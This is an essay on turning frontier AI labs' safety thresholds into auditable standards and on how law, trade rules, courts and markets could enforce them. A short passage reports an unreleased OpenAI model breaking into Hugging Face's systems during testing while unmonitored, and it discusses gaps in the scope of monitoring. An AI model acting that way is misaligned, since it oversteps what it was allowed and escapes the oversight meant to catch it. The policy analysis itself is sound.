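Anthropic wrote in July that the definition of its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 10 November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the day before the filing, the company had published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The paper notes that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. An auditor could examine the assumptions behind such a forecast but could not verify it against a test result.

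Commercial interests make agreement even harder. A strict threshold most burdens the lab that is about to reach it, while a lab a year behind may welcome it. OpenAI said its tighter controls in the summer of 2026 brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A competitor with no cyber threshold would not have had to stop at the same point.

Leading figures in the industry now support shared limits in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes speed limits on AI research by AI. OpenAI proposed in late November that developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it left open the exact threshold and how to pass the first check. A standard would have to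 specify both before anyone could certify against it.

### A cyber commitment as an auditable clause

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good test case because the company has had to apply it. A model reaches the threshold if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

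In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached it. A standards committee might turn the commitment into something like this, with illustrative numbers:

> At least every four weeks during training, the developer shall test the model against ten fully updated products that an independent laboratory has chosen. If the model takes control of three or more of the products after receiving only a written goal, the developer shall within 24 hours stop every training run that updates the model. The developer shall not restart a run until an independent assessor confirms in writing that each control in Annex A is working on that run. The developer shall keep records of tests, stops and restarts for five years.

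| OpenAI's wording | What an auditor could not settle | Replacement in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| "many" systems | How many are enough | Three out of ten |
| "hardened" | How well defended, and in whose opinion | Fully updated products that a laboratory has chosen |
| "without human intervention" | Whether staff may repair a tool or give a hint | Only a written goal |
| "halt further development" | Whether small runs may continue | Every run that updates the model, within 24 hours |
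| "specified" safeguards | Whether they must work or only exist on paper | An assessor's written confirmation |
| "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How much risk may remain | None |

The clause has no replacement for "sufficiently minimize", the test that OpenAI applies before releasing a model. Annex A could list controls and an assessor could confirm that they worked, but the remaining risk might still be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

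The Astra case also shows that a precise rule can be weaker than a vague one. The main examples OpenAI published from its expert-led tests involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, but two products out of ten would not have triggered the clause. It used its discretion to reach the stricter judgment. Another company, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, could use the same discretion to decide that two systems were not "many".

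The clause would have been stricter about stopping. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical. Whether this amounted to halting "further development" depends on when Astra reached the threshold, which work counts as development and when OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards. Under the clause, an auditor could compare the time of the test result with the log of each training run.

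OpenAI can write checkable rules when it describes its operations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system flags worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An auditor could check compliance by reading the timestamps on a sample of alerts. To turn these rules into a standard, drafters would mainly need to change "aim" and "expected" to "shall".

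The scope of the monitoring is a weaker point. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, so someone must first judge how capable a model is. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the chief scientist's account, that the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated it. A standard could avoid that judgement by requiring monitoring whenever a model under development can use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so smaller developers would probably resist monitoring weak models.

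### Who can change the text

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise.

Anthropic said the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, the company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

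Two commitments to delay remain. First, if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a competitor that has not contained the risk.

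The reasoning is plausible for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but any lab can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them stops. The timing also matters when deciding how far to trust a voluntary promise. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before having to act on it. Two weeks earlier it had reported that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult", though this does not prove that the approaching threshold caused the change. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite had started as models were approaching or reaching those levels.

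Anthropic dropped the promise but has still paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and its customers and competitors cannot plan around it.

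Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. To remove a clause from an ISO standard, a company would have to persuade national delegations, including some advised by its competitors. It could still abandon the standard, but its certificate would lapse and customers would see the lapse.

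Certificates might also make the remaining commitments more useful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether competitors have strong protections, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer lacks comparable safeguards before relaxing its own. A credible certificate would give both companies better evidence than rumours and published summaries.

Writing definitions into a standard would make mistakes slower to correct. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic fixed the wording in five weeks. A standard that left such definitions in company documents could still regulate how companies change them. It could have required Anthropic to give three months' notice of the February change and to have an auditor list the commitments it was dropping, although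 Anthropic could still have dropped them.

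## How law makes a voluntary standard binding

A company can usually drop a promise in its own safety framework because no law holds it to that promise. Governments and courts can change this in several ways. A legislature can order companies to follow a standard, and a regulator can accept compliance with a standard as evidence of compliance with the law. Governments face pressure under trade agreements to base their rules on international standards. When judges decide whether a company was careless, they look at what its industry normally does.

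### Accounting standards in EU law

The IASB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit organisation. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply the board's accounting standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each jurisdiction's own law makes the standards binding.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) applies to companies whose shares or bonds trade on a regulated market in a member state. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005, they "shall prepare their consolidated accounts in conformity with the international accounting standards" that the EU has adopted. Consolidated accounts treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. Member states could let some companies wait until 2007, including those already using another accepted set of standards because they were listed outside the EU.

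The European Commission decides separately whether the EU will adopt each IASB standard. It may adopt a standard only if it gives a true and fair view of a company's finances, is "conducive to the European public good" and produces information that investors can understand, rely on and compare. EY (2026) explains that the Commission did not think it politically or legally appropriate to hand accounting rules unconditionally to a private organisation it could not influence.

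The Commission used this power with IAS 39, an IASB standard that let companies choose to record financial assets and debts at their current value. The Commission left this option out when it first adopted the standard and accepted an amended version a year later, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *EC adopts fair value option of IAS 39*. Agence Europe reported in *EFRAG launches consultation on amendments to IFRS standards* (2026) that banks in the EU were still applying "a specific adaptation" of the international rules in February 2026. A private board can therefore write text that becomes law, but a large enough jurisdiction can refuse parts of it.

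The EU also helps fund the IASB. The European Commission's *The activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2026) puts its grant at €3.05 million, or 17% of contributions, the largest share. The Commission also sits on the Monitoring Board, the public authorities that appoint the foundation's trustees. The IASB is still private, but the governments that rely on it now have a say in how it works.

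The foundation's good reputation in accounting was not enough to get its newer standards, on sustainability reporting, into EU law. The European Commission has no legal mandate to adopt them, and the EU has written its own, although it tries to keep the two sets compatible. Forty jurisdictions have adopted the foundation's sustainability standards, use them in some other way or are preparing to.

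A legislature could apply the accounting approach to AI by requiring developers to follow a named body's standards, with a public authority approving each one. It would need a text worth adopting, and the frontier labs do not yet have a common document. When the EU passed its accounting regulation, the IASB's predecessor had been publishing standards for more than 25 years.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

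American states have started with the labs' own documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus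 best practices".

California's SB 53 requires a company to explain how it "approaches" standards in its framework, but does not name one it must follow. The company could presumably write that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable. But it must also "comply with" its framework, so if the framework commits it to a standard, breaking the standard also breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

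A company can still avoid a standard by changing its framework. It must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. Publication might embarrass a company that dropped an important standard, but it would not prevent the change.

SB 53 has made one industry practice, publishing a framework, compulsory. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The practice went from Anthropic's first policy to a legal duty in a little over two years, without a standards body in between, whereas HACCP took decades. But California adopted only the format. A framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection against theft of the model, all of which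 the labs already wrote about, and each company still sets its own thresholds and safeguards.

Standards could enter the law in two other ways. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", taking account of "widely accepted national and international standards". If the legislature acted on the advice, an ISO definition could influence which companies the law covers. California's emergency services office can also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on reporting incidents. A developer that chooses this option breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal document, even if that document is not itself binding. A private standard does not qualify directly, so a federal agency would first have to put it into guidance.

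New York and Illinois have used much of the same text, New York in the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (*S. 8828*) and Illinois in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
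| What the framework must say about standards | How the developer "approaches" incorporating them | "In detail", how the developer "handles" incorporating them | How the developer "approaches" incorporating them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
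| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The technology industry objected, and the governor signed a weaker text closer to California's, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The later amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

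Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must check whether the developer met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the developer commits in that framework to following a standard, the auditor will have to check that commitment too. How much the audits reveal will depend on who conducts them and who pays the auditors.

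SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long had such standards, but none are yet generally accepted for frontier AI. If a private body wrote a credible set before 2028, Illinois law could require auditors to follow it. This may be the easiest way for a new standards organisation to get its work into American law, because the legislature would not have to pass anything else.

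The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer just above the revenue threshold. The company might care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety policy, particularly if it sold to governments or banks.

The three laws could also be a step toward a real standard. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer with contributors including Ziosi (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies ways to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to go further and let agencies start formal standard-setting, draw minimum safety measures from the industry's commitments, and hold companies to them. The state laws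 do not yet require companies to meet a common standard in this way.

The federal government could instead remove the state laws. The president has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the administration has called for federal law to override them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible "prime targets". By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

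### The presumption of conformity

European product law lets companies choose whether to follow a technical standard, but makes it much easier to comply if they do. A regulation sets general requirements, such as that a machine must be safe. The European Commission then asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write the technical details. If the Commission is satisfied with the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets this "harmonised standard" also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity.

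A manufacturer may ignore the standard and use its own method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. This may mean more testing, more legal advice and a greater risk that an inspector disagrees, so a company needs a good reason to refuse the standard even though it is formally voluntary.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* that one of these standards was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. Elliott, an Irish builder, had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building, and Elliott sued. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the European court could interpret the harmonised standard for this kind of stone. The court said it could, because the Commission had requested and supervised the standard and published the reference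 to it, and because compliance with it had legal effects.

The judgment also limited those effects by holding that the presumption of conformity did not decide Elliott's claim, which was about the quality of goods under a sales contract. A supplier can therefore meet a harmonised standard and still lose a contract case to its customer.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the same system. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The two bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The legal duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to August 2028, largely because the standards were not ready.

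Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* found that the Commission had intervened in the committees' work in exceptional ways, including by taking part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The study examined how the Commission keeps control, drawing on policy documents, conference observations and ten research interviews. The Commission's interest is understandable, because a committee of engineers may have no obvious mandate to decide what counts as unfair discrimination. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that interference may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly.

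An ISO standard remains voluntary in the EU unless the European bodies recognise it, as ICC points out. ISO and IEC do have agreements with those bodies that give their work priority when harmonised standards are developed. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot simply present it as proof that it complies with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

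### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2023 request covered high-risk systems, so it did not produce a standard for the general-purpose models that frontier labs develop. The EU has filled the gap with a code of practice, which ICC describes as a bridge to formal standards. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models began.

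The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who follow it write a safety framework, define levels of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office. The experts took most of these steps from frontier labs' own policies and wrote them as instructions to any developer, which is roughly what a standards committee would have had to do.

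About two dozen companies had signed by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

Signing the code has a weaker legal effect than meeting a harmonised standard. Under the Act, developers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. This gives signatories an accepted way to show compliance, but not the presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, can choose its own method, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

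This choice matters more than the equivalent one in California because of the possible fines. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. It can impose these fines only from August 2026, so the code's first year is better evidence of whether companies will sign the code than of whether they will comply with it.

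### International standards in trade law

Governments that write their own technical rules may also have to base them on an international standard. Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires this where "relevant international standards" exist or are nearly complete. A government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

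In *EC – Sardines*, a dispute over tinned fish, Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around Europe and North Africa. Peru exported a related species from the Pacific. A Codex standard allowed sellers to call the Peruvian fish sardines if the label added something to distinguish it, such as its country or region of origin.

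In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It found that the Codex standard was relevant because it covered the same product, and that the EU's rule contradicted the standard and so could not have been based on it. The EU said it wanted to protect consumers from confusion, but the Appellate Body agreed with Peru that a more specific label would do this. It also held that an international standard could count even if the body that produced it had not adopted it by consensus. The voluntary standard had thus limited what the EU could legislate, and the EU later changed its labelling rules.

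Qualifying would be harder for an AI safety standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and it rejected an organisation that countries could join only by invitation. ISO and IEC should pass this test. A consortium run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fail it if the founders chose the members, although it could hand its standard over to ISO.

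It is also unclear whether the agreement covers frontier models. As Cihon pointed out, it applies only to products and related production methods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. A model that customers download, or a robot with a model inside it, might be closer to a product. The WTO's agreement on services also mentions international standards, but mainly requires that a country's use of them count in its favour when others challenge its rules.

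Even then, the standard would have to cover the same subject as the regulation. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it would be a poor basis for a rule on how much help a model may give someone designing a pathogen. A government could also argue that a standard written by compromise was too weak for the level of safety it wanted. Its argument would be stronger than the EU's was about sardines, because the potential harm is much greater and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

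Enforcement has become less reliable too. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. The EU and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals, but the United States has not. Trade law gives governments a reason to prefer an ISO standard to a consortium's, but it does not require them to regulate AI.

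### Industry custom in court

A court may consider a standard in a negligence case even if no regulator has adopted it. The plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and the usual practice of other firms in the industry is evidence of what is reasonable. A company will have trouble justifying the lack of a precaution that its competitors take.

The reverse argument, that a company was careful because it did what everyone else did, is less reliable. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges along the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Their owners could say that most tug companies did not supply radios to their crews. In 1932 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, still found the tugs unseaworthy. Radios were cheap, and he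 thought a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. He wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. American courts have traditionally made an exception for doctors, whose professional custom largely defines the care they owe, partly because judges and juries lack medical expertise. AI developers might ask for similar treatment, but they would have a weaker claim. Medicine has long-established professional bodies, while the frontier labs have only a few years of policies, whose basic thresholds differ.

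Someone harmed by an AI model could use the labs' published frameworks, the EU code or an ISO standard as evidence of what a careful developer does. A developer that had followed a respected standard could cite this in its defence, and a court might well be persuaded. But the court could also decide that the standard left out an obvious precaution. Compliance with the new state laws would not settle the matter either. SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words.

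Those two laws also bar private lawsuits for violations of the acts, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. A victim would therefore have to bring an ordinary claim such as negligence, using the developer's published framework as evidence. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence, so a lab that makes unusually strict promises gives future plaintiffs more to use against it, and its lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer wording. A common standard would reduce this problem because other labs would have made the same promises.

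Negligence law works best when someone can identify the harm, connect it to a defendant and collect damages. A stolen model or an AI-assisted attack may involve several companies and criminals, which makes that connection harder to prove. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer can pay. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to follow a good standard, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that applies before the harm occurs.

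### How one market's rule spreads abroad

A company may follow a foreign law at home because it does not want to run two versions of its business. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called one form of this the California effect. California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to sell cars there. Other states then adopted the stricter limits, since carmakers had already shown they could meet them. Vogel argued that trade can spread strict rules when a large, rich market requires them.

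Law professor Anu Bradford made a related argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She distinguished companies that voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide from governments that copy those rules into their own law. Voluntary adoption by companies often leads governments to copy the rules, through lobbying like DuPont's over ozone-depleting chemicals.

Bradford set out five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large for companies to give up, its government must be able to enforce the rule, and the rule must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rule must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, using one version everywhere must be cheaper or more practical for a company than treating each market separately.

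Companies' responses to the EU's data protection law show why the last condition matters. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights under that law to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms the same year so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept those users outside the law. Both companies were subject to the same rule in Europe, but Facebook found it worthwhile to separate its users.

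A lab should find it fairly hard to follow safety rules for AI training in one market and not in others. It trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and then sells access to it in many countries. If a law requires the lab to protect the model from theft or test it before training continues, the benefit and the cost extend to the whole company. New York's law also covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so a developer that still serves customers there can't avoid the law by moving its offices.

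Companies can more easily limit their compliance to one region when a rule governs a model's release. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next model that handles images and text from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. A company can also limit a feature to certain countries or add a safeguard only for some users. A strict EU rule on release may therefore lead a company to offer a cautious version in Europe and the ordinary one elsewhere.

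California's approach has already spread through legislation in other states. Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois then adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

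This is only partly the effect Vogel described, in which the stricter rule wins. Illinois added audits to California's model, but New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut its penalties by 90% to bring its law closer to California's. Companies and legislators can use an existing template to resist a stricter law as well as to improve a weaker one.

A large jurisdiction can also stop a rule from spreading. The United States lets foreign companies listed on its stock exchanges file accounts under the IASB's standards, but requires American companies to use its own. China could do much the same with AI. A Chinese developer that wants European customers must comply with the AI Act, but one that sells only in China has no commercial reason to follow Californian or EU rules. It would have to comply if the Chinese government wrote a similar standard into law, and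 the government would probably find it easier to adopt an ISO standard that Chinese experts had helped draft than one written by three American companies.

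## How buyers, insurers and payment networks enforce a standard

Commercial pressure can push firms to follow a standard even when no law requires it. A shop that fails to protect card numbers as Visa and Mastercard require can face fines and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards. Large customers and insurers have spread standards for quality, environmental management and electrical safety in similar ways.

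### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. It has twelve general rules, each with requirements detailed enough for an outside assessor to check. For example, the rule on protecting stored data bars a shop from keeping a card's security code after the bank approves the payment.

*Government and Private Sector Roles in Providing Information Security* (MacCarthy, 2012) explains why the card companies wanted such a standard. When a thief uses stolen card details, American law protects the cardholder, and the loss usually falls on the bank that issued the card. The details may have leaked from a payment processor, which has too little reason to spend money on security because it pays nothing towards the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party's conduct imposes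 on someone else.

Visa and MasterCard started separate security programmes in the early 2000s and harmonised them in 2004, which gave merchants one set of rules. In September 2006 they joined American Express, Discover and JCB in founding the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve assessors, according to the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). Merchants and banks could join the council, comment on drafts and elect advisers. Each card company kept its own compliance programme, and the council has since said it plays no part in enforcement.

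The card companies enforce the standard through banks. A merchant takes cards under a contract with an "acquiring" bank, which has its own contract with the card network. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) makes the acquiring bank responsible for checking its merchants and for reporting on the larger ones twice a year. Mastercard does not accept compliance documents directly from merchants, according to its *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). It can therefore enforce the standard at a corner shop on another continent without dealing with the owner.

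Mastercard's checks depend on a merchant's size. A merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year needs an annual assessment by an approved outside assessor or a certified member of its own staff. Most smaller merchants can fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and the smallest must comply but usually don't have to prove it to Mastercard. Fines for non-compliance escalate. A bank that follows the programme may pay less after a data theft, and merchants that use safer technology, such as chip cards, can earn an exemption from the annual check.

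Mastercard is less strict with its member banks. They must follow either PCI DSS or ISO/IEC 27001, but they do not have to validate their compliance. Mastercard alone decides how to interpret the programme's rules. Legal scholars disagree about whether this arrangement is fair or efficient. Brown and Epstein, in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (2008), argue that banks, merchants and consumers choose to use cards in a competitive market, and that governments would be unlikely to improve on the contracts they reach. Levitin, in *Private Disordering* (2011), replies that the strongest party sets the terms, and that losses often fall on the party least able to reject them, even if it can do little to prevent fraud.

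The disagreement depends largely on whether a merchant can refuse to accept cards. Law360's *The Liability Merchants Face After Payment Card Incidents* (2016) describes accepting them as "not really a choice" for merchants. If that is right, PCI DSS is fully a de facto rule, and Levitin's worry applies to any AI standard backed by the same kind of power.

### How many merchants comply

According to Visa figures that MacCarthy cites, the share of the largest American merchants that had validated their compliance rose from 36% in December 2006 to about 90% in 2009.

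Fewer firms stay compliant between assessments. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* draws on interim checks that assessors carry out some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations checked had passed before. The share with every required control in place peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 14.3% in 2023. Verizon attributes part of the latest fall to the move to a new version of the standard. Its data come from assessment reports rather than a random sample of merchants.

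The same checks found only 4.5% of controls missing in 2023. A typical firm therefore meets most of the standard's requirements but lets a few controls lapse after the assessment. Whether those lapses matter depends on which controls they affect, since a single gap can be enough to let a thief in.

Visa said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because if most firms are missing a control or two on any given day, investigators who search a breached company will usually find a missing one. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, calls the result a "Catch 22-like scenario" for companies such as Heartland Payment Systems, which said it had passed an inspection shortly before its breach. MacCarthy explains such cases more charitably, saying that assessors examine samples on a particular date and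 can miss things.

The card companies wrote and spread their standard without a government mandate, but the government helped enforce it. From 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought cases against companies with poor data security, and its complaints closely followed the card standard. It accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale of storing card data for up to thirty days without a business need, "in violation of bank rules". Lawyers began warning clients that breaking the industry standard could get them into trouble with the FTC, and MacCarthy credits the agency with part of the rise in compliance.

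### Standards that travel up supply chains

Most industries have no equivalent of a card network, but a large customer can still make certification a condition of its orders. ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards that includes the certifiable standard ISO 9001, spread partly this way. The first certificates date from 1987. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reports that the number of certificates grew from 27,000 in 48 countries in 1993 to more than 400,000 in 158 countries and territories by the end of 1999. Certification cost a firm about $187,000 on average in 1996, and evidence that it improved quality or sales was mixed.

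Guler and colleagues studied 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 to find out why so many firms paid for quality certification. Their results pointed to governments and foreign multinationals as the main sources of pressure. The initial push for the standards came from energy, defence and telecommunications, where the state is often a customer or a producer, and some EU directives required certified quality systems. Firms also appeared to imitate competitors in countries with a similar position in world trade.

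Corbett (2006) tested the role of customers more directly in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, using a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers, and they then asked their suppliers abroad to do the same. The standard later spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries, including some that did not export to Europe. The survey results were consistent with this explanation for part of the standard's growth.

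Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, if a country's main export markets had adopted it. Trade could presumably also discourage certification, since exporters whose customers don't care about a certificate have little reason to buy one. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled twenty years of such studies. They found substantial publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published, but still found an effect of exporting after correcting for it.

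A certificate seems to help a firm mainly when it first enters a market. In firm-level data from Ecuador, Blyde (2025) found that ISO 14001 certification made a firm more likely to become an exporter but did not increase how much it exported or how fast its exports grew. A foreign buyer can learn something about a new supplier from its certificate, but after a few deliveries the buyer has better information.

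### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

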